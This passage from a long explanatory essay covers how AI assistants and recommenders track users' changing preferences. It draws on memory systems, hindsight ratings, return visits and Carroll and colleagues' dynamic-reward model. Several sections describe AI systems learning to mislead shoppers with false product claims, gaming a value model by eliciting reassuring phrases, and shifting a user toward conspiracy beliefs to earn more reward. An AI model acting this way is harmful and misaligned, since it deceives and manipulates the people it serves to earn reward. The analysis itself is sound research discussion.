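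The app now predicts that Alice would rate another salad at about 4.3 if asked again this evening, and at about 6.3 next month. It can therefore suggest something else tonight without removing salads from next month's plan.

If Alice gives more 3s, their effect on the lasting part depends on when she gives them. Ignoring any drift in the meantime, the estimate of her lasting preference would be:

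| Number of 3s | All in one evening | On well-separated evenings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

Averaging ten answers from one evening cancels out the noise, but the person gave them all in the same mood, so the app has no way to separate the effect of the mood from that of the preference.

### What ten ratings from one evening are worth

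In this example, mood accounts for 2.4 of the 4 points of variance in Alice's answers, so two answers from the same evening have a correlation of 0.6. When *n* ratings all have the same correlation ρ with each other, their average is as informative as that of a smaller number of independent ratings:

equivalent independent ratings = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten ratings with a correlation of 0.6 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6 independent ratings. A thousand ratings from the same evening would count as less than 1.7. Two ratings from different evenings with unrelated moods count as 2, so they are better evidence of Alice's lasting preference than all ten from one evening.

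The evenings have to be far enough apart for the mood to fade. If half of the mood remains after a day, ratings on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.3, and two of them give about as much information as 1.5 independent ratings. Two ratings taken a week apart give almost as much information as two independent ones.

Comparing answers at different intervals separates drift from noise, and it can also show how much of the variation comes from mood. In this example, the average squared difference between two answers is 3.2 if they are minutes apart, which is all noise, and about 8 if they are a week or two apart, because the mood has changed too. Any further increase over several months is drift in the lasting preference. A system that treats every click as separate evidence skips this comparison, so it will count forty videos watched in one sleepless night as forty reasons to change the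 user's profile.

### Has Alice changed her mind?

A weakness of the two-part model is that it assumes lasting preferences change gradually. Even after Alice rates salad a 3 on ten separate evenings, the model's estimate of her liking for it is 4.3. People sometimes change their minds overnight, and an assistant can handle those cases by treating whether the preference has changed as a yes-or-no question.

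Take Alice's instruction to refuse her requests for fast food. Suppose that before she makes any request, there is a 10% chance that she has changed her mind about the diet. If she has, the chance that she will ask for fast food on a given evening is 0.9. If she hasn't, it is 0.3, because she is sometimes tired and hungry. A request is three times as likely if she has changed her mind, so by Bayes' rule each one triples the odds. They start at 1 to 9:

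| Requests, each on a separate day | Odds that she has changed her mind | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |

Whether 50% is enough to place the order depends on what each kind of mistake would cost.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent once we know whether Alice has changed her mind. If she hasn't, asking on Monday makes her no more likely to ask on Thursday. This is clearly false for requests on the same evening. If the assistant refuses and she asks again ten minutes later, she is probably still just as hungry, so the second request adds almost no evidence that she has changed her mind. The assumption can also be false for requests on different days, since a single stressful month at work could lead her to ask every evening.

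Evenings without a request are also evidence. Alice is seven times as likely to pass up a chance to ask for fast food if she still wants the diet as if she no longer does (0.7 against 0.1). One such evening after two requests would cut the probability of a lasting change from 50% to about 13%. An assistant that records only her requests would miss this evidence and become too confident that she has changed.

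The result also depends heavily on how likely Alice is to give in to temptation when she hasn't changed her mind. If that probability is 0.6 instead of 0.3, three requests raise the probability that she has changed her mind to only 27%. Repeated requests are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting change when they come from people with a strong present bias, who are also the people most likely to have asked for help resisting temptation.

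### Two memories with different speeds

*Remembering What Lasts, Adapting to What Changes* (Hou, 2026) describes a recommender called MATE that keeps a long-term and a short-term memory for each user. When the user chooses a new item, MATE scores it separately for each memory, and each score determines how strongly the item affects that memory.

The short-term score depends on how many of the user's choices from the past seven days were similar. It never falls below 0.2, so a completely new interest can still register. For the long-term score, MATE excludes the last seven days, groups older choices by calendar month, and calculates the share of those months that contain a similar choice. The score is zero unless there are matches in at least two months and the earliest match is at least 30 days old, so even a large burst of similar choices in one week can't enter the long-term memory.

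For example, one customer in Hou's data from Amazon's beauty section reviewed a nail-polish thinner in October 2016 and then eight nail polishes on a single day in November. Under Hou's rule, none of the eight would have affected the long-term memory, because only one earlier month contained any reviews. When the customer reviewed another polish in April 2018, both earlier months contained a match, and that one polish entered the long-term memory at full strength.

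The memories also fade at different speeds. After 100 more choices, the short-term memory retains about 22% of its earlier contents and the long-term memory 99.7%. Because fading depends on the number of choices, not on time, a record of a mood could remain after a month in which the person didn't use the service.

Hou tested MATE on film ratings, beauty reviews and short videos. MATE scored 7% to 13% higher than the best competing system on a measure of how close to the top of the list it ranked the user's next choice. The task was hard for all the systems, and MATE's top ten included that choice only 2% to 3% of the time, from more than 10,000 candidates. MATE's score fell by 4% to 19% when Hou let every choice affect both memories at full strength. It fell more, by 33% to 56%, when MATE had to use the two memories in fixed proportions instead of adjusting them to the user's recent choices.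 Choosing how much weight to give each memory at a given moment therefore seems at least as important as choosing what to store.

In a more specific test, Hou used people who switched from a recurring interest to a different one and then went back. MATE predicted these returns 21% to 36% better than a version with one memory, and it also better predicted when people would stay with the new interest. The one-memory version had only half as much storage, which may explain some of the difference. MATE did just as well when Hou stopped updating its memories before the test began, so the experiments don't show that continued updating helped.

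### Scoring how stable a preference is

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memories and Beyond*, take a different approach with ChronoProfiler, which builds a written profile of a user from past conversations. It gives each preference three scores between 0 and 1:

- support = 1 − e^(−number of mentions / 3)
- duration = 1 − e^(−days between first and last mention / 150)
- recency = e^(−days since last mention / 60)

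Several mentions in one conversation count once, which deals with the problem of the ten ratings from one evening. Suppose Alice has mentioned salads in six conversations over 300 days, most recently a month ago, and has asked for fast food on each of the last three evenings:

| Preference | Support | Duration | Recency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salads | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Fast food | 0.63 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

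The new preference scores high enough to influence an answer but stays below the old one. The table uses a simple average, but ChronoProfiler gives more weight to whichever scores vary most across that user's preferences. It then rescales the results so the user's least stable preference gets 0 and the most stable gets 1. The language model receives these scores alongside the preferences when it answers.

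Zhou and colleagues tested the system on seven people who had supplied and annotated years of their own photos and videos. Adding the stability scores improved answers about the person's habits, and about how and why they had changed, by 0.3 to 2.7 points out of 100, depending on which of three language models the system used. But it made open-ended recommendations about 2.4 points worse with all three. The researchers think the scores emphasised recurring preferences at the expense of details that mattered on a particular occasion. Seven people are too few to show how large either effect is, but the trade-off is plausible, since someone who wants a restaurant for an anniversary may not want the kind of place they usually go to.

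### Recording a change without deleting the past

When a new preference contradicts an old one, some memory systems delete the old one. If the new preference turns out to be a passing mood, the system has lost the information it needs to correct the mistake. ChronoProfiler keeps both as separate dated entries, and two other systems store the change itself.

In *TSUBASA* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a language model compares each new fact about a user with the existing memory. If the two conflict, the model combines them into one statement of what the person used to prefer, what they prefer now and when this changed. It also replaces words like "yesterday" with actual dates, so that the note is still clear if the system retrieves it a year later.

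On a set of questions about long conversations, this system did no better overall than simply adding every new fact to the memory. An AI judge marked about 72.5% of the answers correct for both. But the system was better at questions about time (42% correct, against 34%) and slightly worse at looking up single facts (82% against 85%). The results on time are more relevant to telling old preferences from current ones.

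*TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a system that stores each preference change as a record of the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date the new one took effect. It flags a message as a possible change when the message fits a topic the user has discussed before but mentions different things. Once several such messages have accumulated, a language model compares them with the user's history and decides whether anything has changed. This makes the system less likely to record a change because of one ambiguous remark, though a user who sent several messages in one bad evening might still trigger the comparison.

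In tests on invented users, the system was the most accurate overall in every setting, by roughly 2 to 5 percentage points. For one model with long histories, adding the records of changes to a memory of plain facts raised accuracy by 5 points on questions about why a preference had changed, but lowered it by 3 points when users wanted ideas they hadn't tried.

Keeping the history makes mistakes reversible but doesn't prevent them. If a system wrongly records that Alice has given up her diet, the note will have a date and perhaps a reason, and will look just like the record of a real decision.

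### How often interests change, and how often assistants miss it

The 1,554 sustained interests in *PersonaMem-v3*, which researchers at Meta and two universities released in August 2026, fall into four groups:

| Pattern | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced | 77% | The user keeps returning to the interest |
| Diminishing | 13% | The interest fades |
| Emerging | 8% | The interest grows into a new focus |
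| Bursty | 1% | A short spike |

These figures suggest that a system should usually expect an established interest to continue, but they depend a good deal on how the researchers made the data. The researchers started with records of real social media activity, in which roughly 95% of the signals were indirect, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it. To protect privacy, the records had been turned into artificial users, each drawn from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests. The researchers selected 200 of these users, with more than a million recorded actions in total, and had GPT-5.5 infer their preferences and generate the rest of their digital activity, including conversations with a chatbot.

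A history pooled from ten people may look steadier than one person's, because the ten are unlikely to lose interest in something in the same week. The records also cover only 30 days, so a "reinforced" interest is one that lasted a few weeks, and almost none would qualify as long-term under Hou's rule. Bursts are rare partly because the analysis covered only sustained interests.

The benchmark also tests what assistants do when a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise or arranging to ship a car, has expired. The best system, GPT-5.5 with a written summary of the user that it updated as it read, still relied on the outdated interest in 25.7% of cases. Coding agents that searched the user's files did so in 37% to 40% of cases. Mem0, a commercial memory product that retrieves stored facts similar to the question, did so in 51.4%.

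The search agents' results are the most informative because those agents could look up the dates. Even when they found the evidence, they didn't reliably check whether it still applied. Some of these errors may be debatable, since the benchmark's creators had to infer from the records when an interest ended.

### Lasting habits that people don't endorse

All these methods look for preferences that persist, so a well-established bad habit passes every test. If a smoker had mentioned wanting a cigarette in 20 conversations over three years, most recently yesterday, ChronoProfiler's three scores would all be above 0.98. If the smoker also bought cigarettes every month from a shop that used MATE, MATE would find a match in every earlier month and add each new purchase to the long-term memory at full strength. But a decision made this morning to quit would have one mention, no duration and no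 earlier months to support it. Hou cautions that better predictions don't amount to understanding people's motives.

The calculation for Alice has the same gap, because "changed her mind" covers two possibilities. She may have thought about the diet and decided against it, or she may have slipped into a habit of eating fast food that she would still like to break. Suppose each had a 5% chance at the start, and that she would ask for fast food on 90% of evenings in either case. After three requests on separate days, each has a probability of 37.5%. A lasting change is now likely, but the two explanations are still equally likely, and thirty more requests would not change that.

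## Evidence collected later: outcomes, return visits and stated goals

Evidence collected later might show whether Alice has reconsidered her diet or slipped into a habit. She could rate the assistant's help a week later, keep using the assistant or stop, say what she is trying to achieve, or answer questions about how her life is going. OpenAI would need this kind of evidence to keep its promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Each of these measures takes longer to collect than a thumbs-up and still doesn't capture exactly what Alice values.

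### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. If a chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, a shopper who believes it will probably give a good rating. In *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this reward for misleading people by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rated the advice.

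In the main setting, a simulated shopper needs a product with a particular feature. The chatbot can see a table of features and prices for three products, but the shopper can't. The shopper asks questions and then buys one of the products or none. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the shopper discovering that the television they bought isn't 8K. The rater, also a language model, compares the conversation with another one only after this simulation. Training on these comparisons proceeds in the usual way.

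The simulated outcome depends on what the shopper bought, not on how the chatbot described it, so a false claim that leads to a bad purchase now lowers the rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the chatbot's own model runs the simulation. Mistakes in the simulation make the feedback less accurate, but the chatbot can't improve its rating by giving the shopper false hopes.

The researchers scored each purchase by how well it served the shopper. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scores 0.8. When they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero, which is worse than if the shoppers had bought nothing.

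The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two finished chatbots:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returned products | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so a developer comparing them in an ordinary A/B test would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

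Shopping is a favourable case for this method because the researchers told participants which feature they needed, so whether a purchase suited them was a matter of fact. Whether someone should leave their job cannot be settled by looking it up in a table. The simulation also has to include the consequences that matter to the person. For Alice's burger, the developer could show the rater a pleasant evening or a worse blood test, and the rating would depend on that choice. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages.

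### Asking again two days later

Developers can also wait for the real outcome. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, cited earlier on the problem of premature ratings, describes a browser extension called BITE that does this. When someone finishes a chatbot conversation about a topic such as travel or shopping, BITE asks them to rate it. It then checks the emails they open in Gmail for one, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. If it finds one, it shows them the conversation again and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

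Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected second ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours after the first. Participants lowered their rating of how much they trusted the answer 32 times and raised it eight times (p = 0.045). They lowered their accuracy ratings 20 times and raised them three times, but trust was the only one of the five qualities with a statistically significant change. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it.

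These results are exploratory, and the evidence is weak. Only one of five tests on eight people was significant, and more than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework. A matching email doesn't show that the person acted on the advice. Asking people whether they want to revise a rating may encourage them to find fault. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more wary of the chatbot's affirming manner, which may be good for the participant but complicates the measurement. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* acknowledges that the study can't separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one could have predicted it.

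Follow-ups like these also intrude on people's privacy. BITE reads email and records browsing, though it keeps the browsing history on the user's computer and asks permission each time before sharing the part recorded between the two ratings. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. Developers who rely on such data will learn only about people who agree to share it, who may differ from those who refuse.

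### Luck and memory

Outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose one piece of advice works out 70% of the time and another 60%. If a rater sees one outcome of each and only one works out, the advice that worked out will be the worse advice 39% of the time. A simulation can reduce this error by generating many outcomes for the same advice, but a real person experiences only one.

Memory distorts later ratings more systematically. People tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Psychologists call this the *peak-end rule*. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people endured those 60 seconds and then 30 more while the water became slightly warmer. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain overall.

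A simple version of the rule averages the peak and the end. Suppose someone's enjoyment of a conversation with an assistant, measured at five points, is 8, 8, 8, 8 and 4. The average is 7.2, but the remembered value is (8 + 4) / 2 = 6. Another conversation, rated 5, 5, 5, 5 and 9, averages 5.8 but has a remembered value of 9. An assistant trained on people's recollections would learn to make the end of a conversation especially enjoyable. Ratings given at the time are therefore often better than later ones for judging how an experience felt, while later ratings are more useful for judging consequences the person couldn't see at the time.

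### Return visits

Recommender systems can collect later evidence without asking anyone anything, by recording whether people come back. A person often decides to open an app before anything in it can tempt them, so returning may say more about the app's value than staying does. But people also return on impulse. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate the two motives by assuming that impulse fades faster:

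visit rate = base rate + the sum, over past visits, of (a₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂t))

Here *t* is the time since a past visit. On average, that visit's impulsive appeal will trigger a₁ further visits, and its value to the user will trigger a₂. The first effect fades at rate β₁ and the second at a slower rate, β₂.

Suppose an evening of cat videos has an a₁ of 0.4 and an a₂ of 0.1, while an evening of documentaries has the reverse. With *t* in days, a β₁ of 4 and a β₂ of 1, each evening adds the following to the person's rate of visits:

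| Time since the visit | Cat videos (visits per day) | Documentaries (visits per day) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each evening triggers half an extra visit in total, so a platform that only counted visits would value them equally, but the timing of the visits differs. The recommender estimates the fast and slow effects from a user's history, then ranks items by their contribution to the slow one.

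Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will reveal both effects if the model is right, the two effects fade at different speeds and the user sees varied enough content. The proof also assumes that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, but real recommenders constantly respond to past visits. They tested only on artificial data, in sequences of 1,000 visits by a simulated user who behaved exactly as the model assumes. Someone who opens an app once a day would take nearly three years to make that many visits, though a platform could pool data from similar people.

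Habit is a more basic problem, because the model counts any lasting reason to return as value. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, the effects of habit lasted for weeks, so the model would count them as value. People also return because their friends use the service or their employer requires it.

Even so, return visits can correct some mistakes that short tests miss. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and collects public evidence on the same questions. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking, mainly ones that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after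 two years. When YouTube demoted sensational "tabloid-style" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and begun to rise.

Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks, and a test that short would have given the wrong answer in both cases. Longer tests are expensive, and a ranking formula may contain hundreds of terms, so platforms can't run a two-year experiment on each. Analysing past records is cheaper but prone to confounding. If people who comment often also return often, commenting may bring them back, or the most committed users may do more of both.

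### Goals that people state

Someone who wants to watch more history documentaries could also just say so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a recommender that accepts such requests in plain language. It adds one term to the usual engagement score:

score = engagement score + *w* × match with the request

The researchers had a language model judge how well various films fitted 220,000 simulated requests, then trained a smaller, faster model to reproduce those judgments. The system processes each new request once and can then compare it with the whole catalogue, so it can find suitable films that the engagement ranking would never have included.

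The weight *w* determines how much the request matters. Suppose a documentary scores 0.3 for engagement and 0.9 for matching the request, while a cat video scores 0.6 and 0.1. The documentary ranks higher only if *w* is above 0.375. Platforms usually set such weights with A/B tests, and if those tests measure clicks, the resulting *w* may well be below that level. The researchers suggest that users could set the weight themselves.

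Nineteen users of the film website Letterboxd tested the system, spending eight minutes looking for films with ordinary filters and eight minutes with filters and written requests. On seven-point scales, requests raised their sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction with the recommendations from 4.9 to 5.7. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. They marked 16% of the recommendations as interesting with requests and 14% without, but the difference was not significant. Nineteen film enthusiasts are too few to rule out a moderate loss of engagement, and nobody checked whether they later watched the films.

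Most people never state a goal. Participants in a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said that, apart from following accounts, only a few percent of users use the ranking controls. According to a 2021 Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A system therefore shouldn't treat the lack of a stated goal as evidence that a person is content with their feed.

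Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, used a more direct method. They asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would *ideally* want to. From these answers they trained one recommender to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. They then gave new participants a recommendation from one of the two, or a random article. For 2,504 people, the two recommenders would have picked different articles:

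| Result | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service based on ideal preferences. These differences suggest that people care about something that clicks and enjoyment don't measure, and that a company might not lose money by providing it.

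However, the study tested one article in one sitting. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they hadn't chosen it, so the results don't show what would happen if people could keep scrolling past worthy articles. Participants reported feeling better off minutes after reading, too soon for an article on personal finance to have improved their finances. A quick answer about what someone would ideally read is also closer to an aspiration than to a considered preference. Participants may have had the same idea of a respectable article in mind when they answered "would you ideally read this?" and "did it make you better off?"

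### Surveys and fast proxies

Platforms also ask people whether a post was worth their time or whether they want to see more like it. Only a small fraction of users see these questions, so platforms train a model to predict how everyone else would answer and add the prediction to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual items.

One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation in those answers. Such predictions can still improve a feed, because a platform has many posts to choose from. If it picks posts whose predicted answers are two standard deviations above average, the real answers will be about 0.4 standard deviations above average.

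The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" People also rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has offered options running from "not good" through "good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers would justify demoting the posts it already wanted to demote.

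A survey answer about one post is still fairly quick to collect. For slower outcomes, such as whether someone later regrets a decision, a developer can train a *value model* to predict the outcome from the conversation so far. Suppose the model estimates the chance that a user will still be glad of a conversation in a month. The estimate starts at 50%, falls to 40% after the assistant offers empty reassurance and rises to 60% after it asks a useful question. The developer uses each change as the assistant's reward, so the reassurance gets a reward of −0.1 and the question gets +0.2.

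When the month ends, the real outcome replaces the last estimate. If the user is glad, the final reward is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the total is 0.5. If not, the final reward is −0.6 and the total is −0.5. The total depends only on the real outcome and the starting estimate, so the intermediate rewards help identify which replies were useful without changing which conversations score best.

This guarantee disappears if the follow-up never happens. The assistant's reward then depends on the last estimate, so training will favour any reply that raises the estimate, even if it doesn't improve the outcome. For example, a value model trained on past conversations might have learned that people who say "thank you, that's clear" seldom have regrets. An assistant that learns to elicit those words will look successful. The developer can detect this only by continuing to collect real outcomes after each change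 to the assistant, at least from a sample of users. Real follow-ups can also mislead when they consist of the user's own verdict, because an assistant can improve that verdict by persuading the user.

### Well-being as a separate target

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to measure both what people approve of and how their lives go. They call on companies to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. By well-being they mean how far a conversation supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over time, such as less regret, better relationships or more accurate beliefs. Developers could follow up after days or weeks with established questionnaires on life satisfaction and questions about the particular decision. They think immediate preferences are a reasonable target for tasks such as coding and summarising.

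Improving someone's well-being is a different goal from satisfying their preferences, even their considered ones. A person may decide, after careful thought, to look after a sick parent or spend years on a novel, knowing it will make them more tired and less cheerful. An assistant that maximised their score on a life-satisfaction questionnaire might discourage them. It might also raise the score in ways the person doesn't want, such as by steering them away from upsetting news.

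The two targets also call for different measurements. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) asked people for the smallest payment they would accept to give up Instagram for a month, and gave one respondent in a hundred the chance of a real offer. The answers measure how much people want to keep Instagram, not whether they would feel better or worse without it. Someone could demand a large payment and still have a better month without Instagram.

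*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to people who give up AI assistants. The experiment involved 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked the most common ones.

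Compared with the one-day group, people in the two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely. They met more people in person and felt they had more social support, and their working hours didn't change significantly. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. But there was no significant effect on their emotional state or broader measures of well-being. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

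The abstention experiment assigned people at random, which makes it better evidence than earlier correlations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants who spent more time with the model were lonelier and socialised less. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 439 people twice, linked heavier use of companion chatbots to lower well-being through less contact with other people. In both studies, loneliness may have led people to use chatbots more. The abstention experiment gives this explanation some support. If every extra hour with an AI made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern. People who had been using ChatGPT for more months or years did benefit more.

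The experiment has weaknesses of its own. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. About a fifth of the two-week participants who completed it had broken the rules. The researchers adjusted for the missing answers, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about who dropped out. They also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the results leave out those who value it most.

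A developer would have trouble turning such a result into training data, because it compares having an AI assistant with not having one and doesn't identify which answers kept people from calling a friend. The effects of smaller changes are hard to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to a platform's ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people in each group, and an effect of 0.01 takes about 157,000. Well-being surveys can therefore help evaluate a whole product, but they are far too imprecise to score individual replies.

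The conclusion also depends on what is measured. If Zhao and colleagues had measured only emotional state, they would have found no significant benefit from giving up AI. Anderson and colleagues accept that any definition of well-being contains contested values, and that an assistant which pursues one could become paternalistic. They propose letting users choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any objection, and the user could always overrule it. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, since default settings and labels can still steer people. A user who has read about the loneliness result may decide to keep using ChatGPT because it gets their work done, and a lower score on a loneliness scale wouldn't show that the choice was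 wrong.

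## When the system changes the preferences it is tracking

The methods described so far treat people's preferences as something an AI system measures, but what the system shows or tells people can also change those preferences. People then click and rate differently, and developers train the system on those clicks and ratings.

Suppose a viewer likes chess and true crime equally. In the first week, their feed happens to contain more true crime. They get to know the presenters and start following the cases, so they click on more of these videos, and the recommender offers more. A year later, both the latest week of data and the full year's data show a preference for true crime. Changing the forgetting rate won't help, because the recommender helped produce both the recent evidence and the old.

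The record might look much the same if the viewer's tastes had never changed, since nobody can click on a chess video that the feed doesn't offer. A limited selection can also make it hard for viewers to work out their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns what they like from what a provider offers, and who learns little if the features of those offers always vary together. If every true-crime video in the feed also has a witty presenter, neither the viewer nor the platform can tell whether the viewer likes the crime or the wit.

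*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that developers who judge a system only by how well it satisfies the preferences people express can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes what people want.

### A model with changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues, who devised the case of Alice's diet, also built a formal model of the problem. Reinforcement learning usually represents a decision problem as a *Markov decision process*, which has one fixed reward function. Their version, the *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process, has five parts:

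- the possible states of the world, *s*
- the person's possible *cognitive states*, θ, which include any preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how they evaluate things
- the actions the AI can take, *a*
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, which scores the AI's actions as a person in that state would
- the probabilities of each next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action.

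In one of their examples, an AI system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently despises conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a believer. If the system then stopped, he would return to his original views. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions like this:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
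| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob applies his scores to every situation. The current Bob wants the system to leave him alone even if he later becomes a believer, and the believer would want to keep seeing conspiracy theories even if he later stopped believing them. No behaviour is best by both sets of scores, so the designer has to choose which set to use.

One option is to score each action by the preferences Bob has at the time. This gives the *real-time reward*:

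total = R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …

The first push towards conspiracy theories costs 100, because Bob still hates them. Each later push earns 100, because by then he is a believer. The totals depend on the system's *horizon*, the number of steps over which it adds up rewards:

| Horizon | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
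| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Converting Bob produces a higher total reward if the system looks at least three steps ahead. Recommenders that plan ahead and treat each click as a reward maximise something close to this total. Such a system can end up converting people without having that as a goal, if it learns in training that people who see this content go on to click more.

A stronger objection from Bob would only lengthen the horizon needed to make the change worthwhile. If he scored the first push at −1,000, converting him would still produce a higher total reward over any horizon of 13 steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person with two possible cognitive states, when the change is permanent and the effects of each action are certain. If the person's average score per step could be higher after the change than it could ever be without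 it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change.

A defender of real-time reward might reply that Bob's scores must be wrong, because if he dreads becoming a believer, his objection should grow with the number of years he would spend as one. But the believer could raise his own scores in the same way to avoid being converted back, and each would keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's. Adding up their scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both.

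### Eight possible objectives

Whether a system has influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an *influence incentive* if every behaviour that scores best on it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition includes changes that are only side effects. It is hard to apply to a recommender, though, because a feed has to show something.

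Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | The case for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as they are then | They are the one living through that moment | It rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | People often judge better in hindsight | It rewards anything that leaves the person approving |
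| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging every step | Changing the person's mind doesn't change the scoring | It can lock in early preferences, and can still change people as a side effect |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It allows for ordinary changes of mind | It can't help people improve on that path, and can still change them as a side effect |
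| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided that their preferences develop as they would have without the system | It rules out influence | It may leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | The system can't profit from later changes | It ignores delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person, such as a fully informed one | It works if the choice is right | Someone has to make the choice, and serving that version can still change the person |
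| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | No version loses from the system's existence | It often permits only inaction |

Training chatbots on human comparisons resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Final reward makes converting Bob worthwhile even over a single step, because the converted Bob gives 100 to the push that converted him, while the unconverted Bob gives only 10 to being left alone. A shopper can later find out that his television isn't 8K and correct his judgment, but Bob the believer has no similar discovery to correct his.

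### Lock-in

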